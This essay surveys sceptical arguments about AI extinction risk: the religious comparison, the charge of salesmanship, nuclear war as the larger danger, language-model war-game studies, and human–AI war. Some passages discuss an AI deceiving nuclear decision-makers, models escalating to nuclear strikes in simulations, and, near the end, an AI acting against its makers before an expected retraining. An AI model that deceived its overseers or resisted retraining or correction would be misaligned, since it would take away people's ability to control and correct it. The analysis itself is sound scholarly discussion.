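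*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had sought recruits for months. In August, Charles Laughead, Martin's leading follower, sent a letter to more than fifty people. The book says none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. The book also describes similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery lots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. It presents a similar lecture to an Air Force sergeant on December 18 as an example of energetic recruiting.

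The researchers also interfered. Members believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank, and he encouraged them. After the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then begged Laughead to help him with his doubts, came back and announced that his faith had returned. Martin then wrote the famous message. The group soon broke up, and Martin recanted. Several later studies of other groups found that a failed prophecy weakened recruitment or conviction. Kelly also suspects that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones.

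A reply in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the article, points out that Festinger's team then behaved exactly as his theory predicts. When events went against them, they bent the evidence and campaigned for the theory. So Kelly has probably discredited the most famous example of dissonance, but not the theory itself. Sceptics can't assume that people who fear AI would keep believing whatever happened, because the best-known evidence for that behaviour is unreliable.

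### How technological apocalypses spread and fade

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about the history of industry, thinks the religious comparison is slightly inaccurate. His Palladium article *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* points out that Christian millenarians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, whereas modern people fear that technology will destroy civilization. He finds almost no popular fear of that kind before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that industry would end when coal ran out, but the public took little notice. After 1918 nearly every pundit began to predict that new weapons would end civilization, and people have feared one technology after another ever since.

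He thinks each popular fear develops in roughly the same way:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. The assumptions are looser, but the careful writers say so. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive, for example, admitted that it assumed a relatively unrealistic path because that path was easier to analyse.
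3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the caveats.
4. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest. Nobody announces that the apocalypse is off, and usually nobody has refuted the original argument.

The trick, in his view, happens between the first two steps, when "possible in principle" becomes "soon" without a good argument for the change.

Some evidence suggests that fears do succeed one another like this. The two scholars in The Conversation collected 9,380 articles from three American newspapers, published between 1980 and 2023, that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" about nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war dominated until the end of the Cold War. Climate and disease overtook it in the 1990s, and climate led in the 2000s and 2010s. AI hardly appeared before 2016 but passed nuclear war in 2023. But fashion can't fully explain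 the pattern. The first four years of the 2020s produced nearly three times as many stories linking disease to the apocalypse as the whole previous decade, because a pandemic had arrived.

Landau-Taylor's pattern mostly describes how long the public stays interested. If the popular fear of AI began with ChatGPT in late 2022, it should fade between about 2042 and 2052. But if, as he says, people lose interest without anyone refuting the argument, that would not show that the argument was wrong. He concedes this, writing that each prediction has its own reasoning and that people should judge it on its technical merits, especially as technology's destructive power keeps growing. He asks that nobody accept an argument that is missing a critical step. The long record of failed predictions may also be evidence about the next one, depending on how those predictions failed and which of them resemble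 the case of AI.

### Have stories made the danger feel real?

Dylan Baker, a former Google employee who is now lead research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks people who warn of extinction often engage in "magical fantastical thinking" that they picked up from science fiction when young. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne, sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council. Yet in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, he calls the arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps the laboratories recruit people who enjoy it.

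Prospect extends the charge to the audience, arguing that two centuries of stories, from *Frankenstein* through Čapek's robots to the *Terminator* films, have prepared people to believe in a murderous machine before anyone has given them evidence. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9, 2026 that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter responded only with amazement.

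This argument has a sound basis in psychology, since vivid detail misled even the professional forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books, but added that a danger can be easy to talk about without being the greatest one.

It is less clear that stories push opinion in only one direction. A person who has seen *The Terminator* may find an AI takeover easier to imagine, but may also find it easier to laugh at, and "sci-fi" is a popular insult for that reason. Nor does it matter much to the truth of an idea that a novelist had it first. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes them possible. Arthur C. Clarke wrote a story in the 1960s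 about a telephone network that becomes conscious and ends the human race, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, credited it as an inspiration. (If stories about hostile AI can also shape models that train on them, fiction would even be a small cause of the danger.)

### Can anyone test it?

A stricter complaint is that the scenario belongs with fiction because no observation could count against it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, asked in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* what testable hypothesis lay behind the fear and what would falsify it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has argued that AGI is too poorly defined for anyone to evaluate claims about it scientifically. Coxon strengthened the complaint somewhat when he wrote on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs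 to work on it.

The complaint has some force against the headline numbers. Imagine someone who is evenly split between Hubinger's view, with the risk over ten years set at exactly 10%, and the view that there is no risk at all. If ten years pass and everyone is still alive, the chance that Hubinger was right falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

A decade of survival would therefore barely count against him. It would count much more against a forecast of 90%, lowering the probability that the forecast was right from 50% to about 9%. But the people who hold views that strong, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, make their prediction conditional on someone building superintelligence and avoid giving a date, so the passing of time can't refute them either.

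Much of the reasoning behind the numbers is testable, though. Researchers can check whether a model exploits gaps in its goals, hides what it is doing or resists shutdown, and how this changes as models improve. They can also examine individual scenarios. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, concluded that AI could not at that time cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in the command systems, and they named the changes that would alter their conclusion. Andreessen's question is a good one, but people who claim that a superintelligence would be safe also need to provide evidence, and their claim is no easier to test before somebody builds one.

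### The charge of salesmanship

Critics make three accusations, each needing different evidence: that talk of doom attracts investors, that it invites rules which shut out competitors, and that it distracts the public from harms AI companies are already causing.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the subtlest form of the salesmanship argument. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to sell an enormously powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilization. Such a machine could presumably handle ordinary office work too. Coxon wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt", but Serazio answers that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement.

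Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are saying their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *The AI Con*, which Religion News Service quotes, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept that some people who sign public warnings are genuinely worried. They think others, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, want investment in their own ventures, and that MIRI's Malo Bourgon wants funding for a research centre. They summarise their view as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". They also say that nearly all doomers consider AI development a net good, which is a poor description of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want everyone to stop building superintelligence.

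Serazio studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies don't expect fear to sell subscriptions. In at least one exception, a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's Alexa+, the assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, but as a joke about his fears. But the commercials are little evidence of what would persuade investors, who are buying a share of future power and might be impressed by a warning that would put off a customer.

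Safety rules can favour large companies. If a licence costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue has to close. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, describes such rules as walls that well-funded companies can climb and new competitors can't. How well this explains the companies' warnings depends on which rules they ask for. A licence with a high fixed cost favours the leading companies, whereas a limit on how capable the best models may be would restrict them most. Such a limit might also protect their position, though, if rivals could not legally overtake them. Several executives have now called for slowing development at the frontier, and the details of their proposals will be better evidence of their motives than the warnings are.

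Warnings also hurt a company's business. A drug company that told the public its next product might kill every patient could expect regulators to intervene. Members of Congress have already responded to Coxon and Hubinger by calling for action, and Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular. An executive who wanted only to raise money could say that AI will cure cancer, which makes the technology sound just as powerful without frightening people.

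### Who was worried before there was money in it

The facts about Coxon mostly count against the marketing theory. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He has no stake in its valuation, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which would be strange in an advertisement. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake, and said private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

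The blogger Scott Alexander argues more broadly that the fear is not salesmanship. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, are alarmed, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not.

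Alexander also shows that some executives worried long before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei discussed the danger from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped competing laboratories could learn to cooperate on safety. Landau-Taylor, a critic of the doomers, thinks Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Musk and Amodei to start their laboratories. If so, the fear led to the companies, which is the reverse of what the critics claim.

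This refutes the claim that the companies invented the fear to make money, but not Serazio's version, because a belief that someone has held since 2013 can still become useful to a company in the year it lists on the stock market. Money may also determine which sincere people get heard. A company has more reason to promote an employee whose worries make its product sound powerful than one whose worries make it sound shoddy.

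### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

The charge that fear of doomsday distracts from present harms is the easiest to study. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. Those risks include biased decisions, intrusions on privacy, stolen creative work and lost jobs. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in *Prospect* that building rules around a future fantasy means giving up "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

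In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

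Headlines about doom made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so decades of robot films had not made extinction their main worry.

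One result did suggest that reading about doom distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about doom rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The larger third study found no such drop.

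The experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about both things at once, but they measure opinions just after people have read a few headlines. Stilgoe is concerned with what governments do over years. A parliament has limited time to debate AI, and days spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on biased hiring software, a trade-off that participants in the experiments didn't face.

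### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if the critics are right that the fear comes from religion, films and greed, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Judging a claim true or false by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene's ring shape from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream wasn't evidence for the idea, but the idea was correct. LaBossiere similarly argues that even if the leaders of AI companies are lying about the danger, they could be saying something true without knowing it.

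Still, origins aren't irrelevant. Most people can't examine the technical arguments and have to rely on the word of those who can, and how much that word is worth depends on why they give it. Imagine a person who starts with a 10% belief that some danger is real and then hears an expert warn about it. If such experts give the warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the belief should rise to

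$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

Now suppose the expert turns out to be a salesman who would give the warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then not evidence of danger or of safety, so the belief should go back to 10% but no lower. A successful debunking argument only returns a person to what they would have believed without the reason it debunks.

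How much this matters therefore varies between people. Someone who became afraid because Altman sounded afraid should take the salesmanship charge seriously. Someone who has worked through Carlsmith's premises and finds them plausible has little reason to care who first proposed them. The disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews were mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and showing that a speaker resembles a prophet settles none of them. (The pessimists' conclusions also rested on slightly more premises than the optimists', 5.85 on average against 5.47. That isn't what one would expect of blind faith, though a long argument can of course be wrong.)

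Explaining a belief by its origins works equally well on people who aren't worried. Andreessen invests in AI and LeCun runs an AI company, so both would lose money if governments halted development. Most people would rather not believe that their children might die within a decade. Faith in technological progress also has religious roots, as Geraci's work on the optimists shows. Anyone who dismisses the fear because of its origins ought to dismiss the reassurance too, and would then have to examine the evidence about the machines.

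### Apocalypse and extinction

The historian Thomas Moynihan disputes the fear's religious ancestry, arguing in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) that apocalypse and extinction are different ideas. In every traditional story of the end, he writes, the end carries a moral lesson, and value survives in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. Extinction involves no judgment or lesson. People and everything they cared about disappear, and the physical universe carries on.

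Moynihan thinks people could hardly conceive of human extinction until a few centuries ago. Plato wrote of cataclysms that wiped out humanity, but as part of an endless cycle. Even when astronomers of the 1600s accepted that stars and planets could perish, most assumed that new ones full of living beings would replace them. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, the human species would vanish for good. Moynihan credits Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) with the first proper depiction of nature carrying on after people have gone. On his account, the idea of extinction came from the study of fossils, astronomy and probability theory, and people had to overcome religious habits of thought to accept it.

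The distinction doesn't separate everyone who fears AI from end-times prophets. A machine that turns the planet into paperclips fits Moynihan's idea of extinction, since the outcome has no meaning and leaves no survivors. A story in which humanity wins eternal abundance by passing one great test is much closer to an apocalypse, and the same person often tells both. Moynihan is also a visiting fellow at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has some interest in giving the subject a scientific pedigree. But his history is also relevant to people who are calm about AI, because the belief that the universe would never let humanity vanish for good is far older than the fear of extinction. That belief comes from the same religious and mythical sources that sceptics hold against the fear.

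## The case that people will destroy themselves in war first

People who expect humanity to end in war agree with Hubinger and Yudkowsky that humanity could face ruin this century, but they think people rather than machines will cause it, probably with weapons that already exist.

### Three claims about war

Three different claims go under this heading, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

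The mildest version of this case is that war, or some other disaster of our own making, is more likely than a machine takeover. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, argued something close to this two weeks after Coxon resigned. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* gives his ranking of five scenarios by probability. The paperclip scenario is near the bottom, a nuclear war set off by AI is second most likely, and "other humans" are the most likely cause. That top scenario isn't quite a war. Job losses, misinformation and artificial companionship break society until it can no longer support human life. AI plays a part in all five scenarios, so Walsh doesn't compare the risk from AI with the risk of a war that has nothing to do with it.

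Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder who also wrote on the subject in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025, draws the contrast more sharply. His *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* says that "our biggest problem isn't AI alignment but human alignment". He thinks people are lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to make, because somebody would deliberately use a cheap technology that could wipe out the species. We know from history that such people exist, he argues, but there is no known case of a murderous computer. His argument about motive is good, but a machine that kills people as a side effect doesn't need a motive, and a very capable AI might be the cheap technology he fears. Huemer supports work on AI safety, partly because people might deliberately disable a machine's safeguards.

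A much bolder claim is that war will come before anyone builds a dangerous machine. It is hard to find a prominent person who defends this outright, because it requires forecasting both war and AI. In 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer and Turing Award winner, has more cautiously put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at roughly 1% a year.

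Others claim that machines are dangerous mainly as weapons in human hands. In Noema in 2023, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues listed military misuse among the risks they considered more pressing than a rogue superintelligence, and worried that talk of superintelligence would distract regulators from those risks. Gulf News reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents deciding to end humanity than about nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. Business Today, summarising an analysis in MIT Technology Review, points out that armies already use AI in drones and that an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital could kill people without any superintelligence. On this view, AI is part of the danger of war rather than a separate threat.

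### Arsenals without a treaty

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use. Armed forces had deployed about 4,012 of those with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the stockpiled warheads.

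Walsh takes some comfort from the fall in stockpiles since their peak of around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. But the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, by SIPRI's estimate. The number deployed rose by about 100, partly because analysts revised their figures for Russia. For decades the world total has fallen because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than anyone deployed new ones. SIPRI expects that to reverse in the coming years.

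New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump ignored the offer and wants a new treaty that includes China, which has refused to join. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, but even 1,000 would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

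In February the American and Russian governments agreed that they needed to start arms-control talks quickly. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the talks had not begun by late September. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control talks. Putin himself said the statement set no ambitious goals. It is probably better than no statement, and the American and Russian militaries did reopen a direct line of communication in February. But no agreement limits either country's nuclear arsenal, for the first time in more than half a century.

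### How close people have come

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues at the London policy institute Chatham House, describes 13 occasions since 1962 when somebody came near to using nuclear weapons. Several began with a faulty warning. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing, and stood down within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

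The most alarming case may be that of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges around it, and its exhausted captain reportedly wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another officer on board, is usually credited with calming him down, though the story comes from a few witnesses whose accounts differ.

These incidents are hard to turn into a probability. Petrov's superiors might also have spotted the error, in which case it would have taken several more mistakes to start a war. But governments keep such episodes secret, so the list is probably incomplete.

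Nuclear powers have also fought each other directly. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The episode can be read as evidence that deterrence held, or as a warning that everyone had to rely on restraint once the bases had been bombed.

### Mass death or extinction?

Most deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Burning cities produce soot, and a fierce enough fire can carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and crops would fail even in countries that were not bombed.

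Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran climate models with different amounts of soot, fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, and counted how many people the remaining food could support. Three of their scenarios show the range:

| War | Warheads used | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
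|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, large | 250 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smallest war cuts world calorie production by about 7% over the first five years, and the largest cuts it by about 90% at the worst point. These figures assume that countries stop trading food, and they leave out most of what people might do to adapt, such as growing hardier crops or making food in factories. The largest war would use more warheads than the 4,012 that all nine nuclear-armed countries now have deployed, so the two sides would have to draw on their reserves.

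Critics mostly dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the small war between India and Pakistan and the fires it would start. Very little soot reached the stratosphere, and they found no nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the simulated district, modelled on a suburb of Atlanta, contained too little to burn, and that the fires ran for only 40 minutes. Reisner's team answered that adding fuel didn't change the conclusion. Large forest fires offer some evidence that smoke can rise on its own once the sun heats it. Smoke from fires in British Columbia did so for weeks in 2017. But smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low and had little effect on the global climate, though some of the scientists who first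 proposed nuclear winter had warned of a larger one.

If the more frightening model is right, the largest war would starve about four-fifths of the model's 6.7 billion people and leave more than a billion alive, many of them in places like Australia and New Zealand. Walsh guesses that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity. In Scientific American, a member of the RAND team that looked for ways AI could cause "a complete wipeout of our species" doubted that even every existing warhead could kill everyone.

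A nuclear war could easily be a global catastrophe but very probably wouldn't cause extinction. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors permanently lost control of their future. This makes the claim that war is the more likely catastrophe a weaker reply to Coxon or Hubinger. Someone can accept that war is more likely to kill a billion people and still think that AI is more likely to kill everyone. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament ranked the risks in roughly that way.

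Over a longer period, present weapons may not be the right ones to consider. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that nation-states pose a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. Engineered diseases are one obvious worry. But the argument with Hubinger is about what could happen within decades.

### What "first" means

Saying that war will come first treats the two dangers as competitors in a race, and statisticians have a standard way of handling such races. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year brings a 0.1% chance of a war that ends AI development for good and a 0.3% chance that machines kill everyone. Either event would rule out the other. The two yearly risks add up to 0.4%, and over 50 years they compound to a chance of $1 - e^{-0.004 \times 50} = 1 - e^{-0.2}$, or about 18%, that one of the two happens.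 War makes up a quarter of the yearly risk, so it gets a quarter of the total:

$$P(\text{war first}) = 0.25 \times (1 - e^{-0.2}) \approx 4.5\%$$

$$P(\text{machines first}) = 0.75 \times (1 - e^{-0.2}) \approx 13.6\%$$

Now raise the risk of war tenfold, to 1% a year. War becomes much the likelier of the two to come first, but the danger from machines hardly falls:

| Yearly risk of war | Does war end AI development? | War comes first, within 50 years | Machines kill everyone within 50 years |
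|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Yes | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| 1% | Yes | 36.8% | 11.0% |
| 1% | No | 36.8% | 13.9% |

In the last row, the survivors of the war go on building AI, and the machines are as dangerous as they would have been without the war. A high risk of war therefore lowers the risk from machines only to the extent that war stops people from building them.

Whether a war would stop dangerous machines from being built depends on the war. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could set AI back by years even without nuclear weapons. A full nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States would probably set it back by decades. But a limited war could easily bring dangerous machines closer. The Second World War produced radar, the atomic bomb and some of the first electronic computers, and a government fighting for its life is unlikely to hold back a useful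 weapon for more safety testing.

The constant yearly risks are unrealistic too. The risk from machines is presumably low until someone builds a sufficiently capable one, so war could come first. But for the bold claim to be right, the wait for such a machine has to be very long or the risk of war very high. If dangerous machines are 20 years away, war is more likely than not to come before them only if its risk is at least 3.4% a year. If they are ten years away, the risk has to be at least 6.7% a year. Had the risk been 3.4% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 7%. Hellman's 1% a year is alarming, but it leaves an 82% chance that the next 20 years pass without a full-scale nuclear war. Someone who thinks dangerous machines are a century away has much better grounds for expecting war first, because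 at 1% a year the chance of war over that century is 63%.

### AI in military decisions

AI could make war more likely well before it could defeat humanity, so the calculation should not treat war and machines as separate dangers.

Armies don't seem to have given AI any part in launching nuclear weapons so far. The News, reporting on SIPRI's findings, says it appears to do only support work in nuclear command, such as maintenance and monitoring. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. RAND's researchers concluded that AI couldn't cause nuclear weapons to be used at the time of their study, but warned that this might change if AI entered the chain of decisions or broke into the systems. Officials say nuclear command is cut off from the internet, but Walsh points out that the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian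 centrifuges, probably arrived on a USB stick.

A machine wouldn't need access to the missiles, however, if it could deceive the people who have it, as in the scenario Stuart Russell described to AFP. A system built to help them could also mislead them by mistake. Petrov doubted his screen because he knew something about how wars start, but an officer who receives a fluent summary that leaves out any doubts may have less reason to hesitate.

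Huemer's example of a machine's mistake is the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a street in Arizona. The software detected her about six seconds before the crash but didn't recognise her as a person in time. A human driver who was watching would have braked. The car had a human backup for this purpose, but she wasn't looking at the road. Keeping a person "in the loop" of a military system could fail in the same way, since people tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

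On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty on these weapons might not cover software that only advises a commander.

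### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues studied what advice such software would give by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn each country chose from 27 kinds of action, which ranged from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations opened with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no crisis.

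All five models the researchers tested showed some escalation, even from the peaceful start, and they tended to build up arms against each other. Nuclear strikes were rare. The base version of GPT-4, which lacked the later training that teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant, was the most reckless. Its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." That model is a poor guide to what an army would buy, but its behavior suggests that the others' restraint came from training that somebody could remove.

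*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares language models with people, which the first experiment did not do. In the study, 214 national security experts worked in teams to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams facing the same crisis. The models often agreed with the experts in broad terms, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected their choices considerably.

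In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced what it meant to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or gave way completely, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when a game had no time limit but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached.

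The 95% is easy to misread because no real person stood to die, and a model may well treat the crisis as the strategy game it is. The rules matter too, since a player that can lose territory but not its children has little reason to give in. Payne did not run human players under the same rules, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. The models tested are also older than today's best. The deadline result still seems worrying because real nuclear crises have deadlines, and a general who tested the model in calm conditions would have misjudged how it behaves under pressure.

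### When a rival has reason to strike

AI could also cause a war without taking part in any decision. A government that believes its rival is about to build a superintelligence may conclude that it will soon be at the rival's mercy, and that it should attack while it still can.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat this threat as a possible source of stability. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, first through espionage and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. If all states expect this, none will make the attempt. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. But everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while outsiders will struggle to tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, so a nervous government might strike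 too early or wait too long.

The invented values from Carlsmith's race show how strong the temptation could be. A country whose rival wins the race can expect an outcome worth 24, and if both sides hold back, each can expect 72. Suppose a country has fallen too far behind to win, and that bombing its rival's data centres would either force both sides to hold back or start a nuclear war worth 0. If the chance of nuclear war is $q$, the attack looks better than waiting whenever

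$$72 \times (1 - q) > 24, \quad \text{so whenever } q < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

On these numbers, a government should accept a 60% risk of nuclear war. Real leaders almost certainly wouldn't, because they give their own cities more weight than those cities get in this calculation and because they doubt that superintelligence is near. But that doubt would weaken as the machines improved. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 over a far less immediate danger.

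The yearly risk of war may depend on how fast AI advances and on whether governments trust each other about it. An agreement to slow the AI race could therefore lower the risks from both war and AI, which is a reason to doubt that people must choose which danger to worry about.

### War between people and AI systems

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, co-wrote *AI Survival Stories* with two other philosophers. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he asks whether the usual causes of war between countries would also apply between humanity and AI systems with roughly human abilities and their own goals.

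He starts from a puzzle about ordinary wars. Fighting destroys things both sides want, so there should always be a deal that both prefer. Imagine two countries that dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. The stronger country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

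Political scientists have two main explanations for why countries fight anyway. The sides may disagree about who would win, so each holds out for more than the other will concede. Or they may be unable to trust a deal, typically because one is growing stronger and will want to reopen it later. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually bad between people and machines. People can't reliably measure an AI system's abilities or read its intentions from its weights, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. An AI's abilities could also jump with the next training run. If the AI side has a 30% chance of winning today and will have an 80% chance next year, people have a reason to fight now, whatever the AI promises. An AI that expects its makers to retrain it next month has a similar reason to act before then.

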